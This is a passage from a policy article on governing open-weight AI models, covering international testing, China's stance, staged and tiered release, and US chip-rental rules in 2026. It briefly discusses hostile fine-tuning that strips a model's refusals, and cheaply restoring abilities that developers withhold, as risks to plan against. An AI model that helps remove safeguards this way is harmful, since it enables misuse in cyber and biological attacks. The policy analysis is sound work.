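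Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China too. China has shown some signs of caution. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 the following month. Beijing may be more concerned with keeping a technological advantage than with preventing misuse.

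Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests letting models into the American market only if they pass tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes starting with tests and standards, then restricting Chinese models. Conditions on market access give a foreign developer a reason to cooperate if it wants American customers, but not if it publishes its weights and seeks no business in the United States.

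On 28 July, Amodei and more than 1,300 other employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. If closed developers slowed down and open ones did not, the gap between them would shrink, which could also shorten defenders' head start.

### Staged release, tiers and testing

Several proposals fall between immediate publication and a ban. They differ in what they can do about derivatives:

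| Proposal | While the developer controls the weights | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Can lead the developer to delay or cancel | Helps defenders know what to expect |
| Staged release | Gives the developer time to find problems and stop | Does nothing about existing copies |
| Downloads for approved users | Limits who can make derivatives | Does nothing about leaked copies |
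| Hosted sandbox | Lets researchers experiment without taking the weights away | Does nothing about copies elsewhere |
| Leaving out a dangerous ability | Makes the original model less dangerous | Forces someone to restore the ability |
| Head start for defenders | Gives them time to repair flaws | Repairs still work, whichever derivative an attacker uses |

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer fully releases a green model, but only if the risk from modified versions is also acceptable. It stages or restricts the release of a yellow model and suspends the release of a red one. The framework, which Z.ai helped to write, cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. But staging reduces risk only if developers or defenders use the time between stages to change something, or if the developer is willing to stop the release.

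*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests limiting downloads of the most capable models to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could work in sandboxes, where they use a model without receiving its weights. Approved downloads would preserve more of the benefits of openness, but they rely on every recipient keeping the files safe. Meta's first LLaMA went only to approved applicants and still leaked within about a week. The paper also recognises that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

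*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that independent public bodies assign each AI model to an access tier. Models for learning could have open weights. Models for research might require registration and identity checks, and the public could not download the most capable models. Assessors would consider a model's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and would assign the highest tier that any of these indicated. A powerful model would therefore not be placed in the lowest tier just because it was called educational.

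Toh and Jain warn that testing an original model reveals little about its derivatives, and they propose checking whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. That check helps assess whether refusals can be removed, but it doesn't cover later improvements, such as those that older Llama models gained through distillation from R1. After such improvements, the assessors could change a model's tier but could not recall the copies.

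Amodei's mandatory tests would have the same limit. To be useful for open weights, they would have to include fine-tuning the model to be dangerous and testing the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Repeated tests would also help. Axios reports that Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months. A developer could change or withdraw a closed model after a bad result, but for an open-weight model that was already public, the result would mainly serve to warn defenders.

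Some developers hope to separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes researching this, staging releases and supporting defenders. Amodei mentions work by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts, so that a developer could withhold some parts. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far shown this only at small scale. The experiments on Evo 2 and on protein models also suggest that, at least in biology, others could cheaply restore some of what a developer leaves out.

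Giving defenders a head start has the most lasting effect because it doesn't depend on controlling the model. A repaired flaw stays repaired whether the attacker uses a derivative, a different model or no AI at all. A head start helps only where a repair exists and people install it in time, so it suits software much better than biology.

### Policy by the end of 2026

The Decoder reports that the administration dropped the strongest options for now after technology companies objected, and turned to making American models more competitive. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration's voluntary testing framework covers models before release and explicitly does not restrict open models already released.

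In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the US government had still not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. Limits on government purchases and companies' own technical defences were part of the response instead. Anthropic, for example, had stopped users from editing their conversation history with Claude, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

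On 15 November the Commerce Department issued a rule close to one of Amodei's requests. American rules already barred Chinese companies from buying certain advanced chips, but were less clear about renting the same chips in other countries' data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule restricts these rentals and places duties on data centre operators, including foreign ones. The rule had not taken effect when the law firm described it on 18 November.

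If the rule works, Chinese developers will find it harder to train a successor to Kimi K3. It will do much less to limit derivatives of the models they have already published, since those derivatives usually take little computing power to make.
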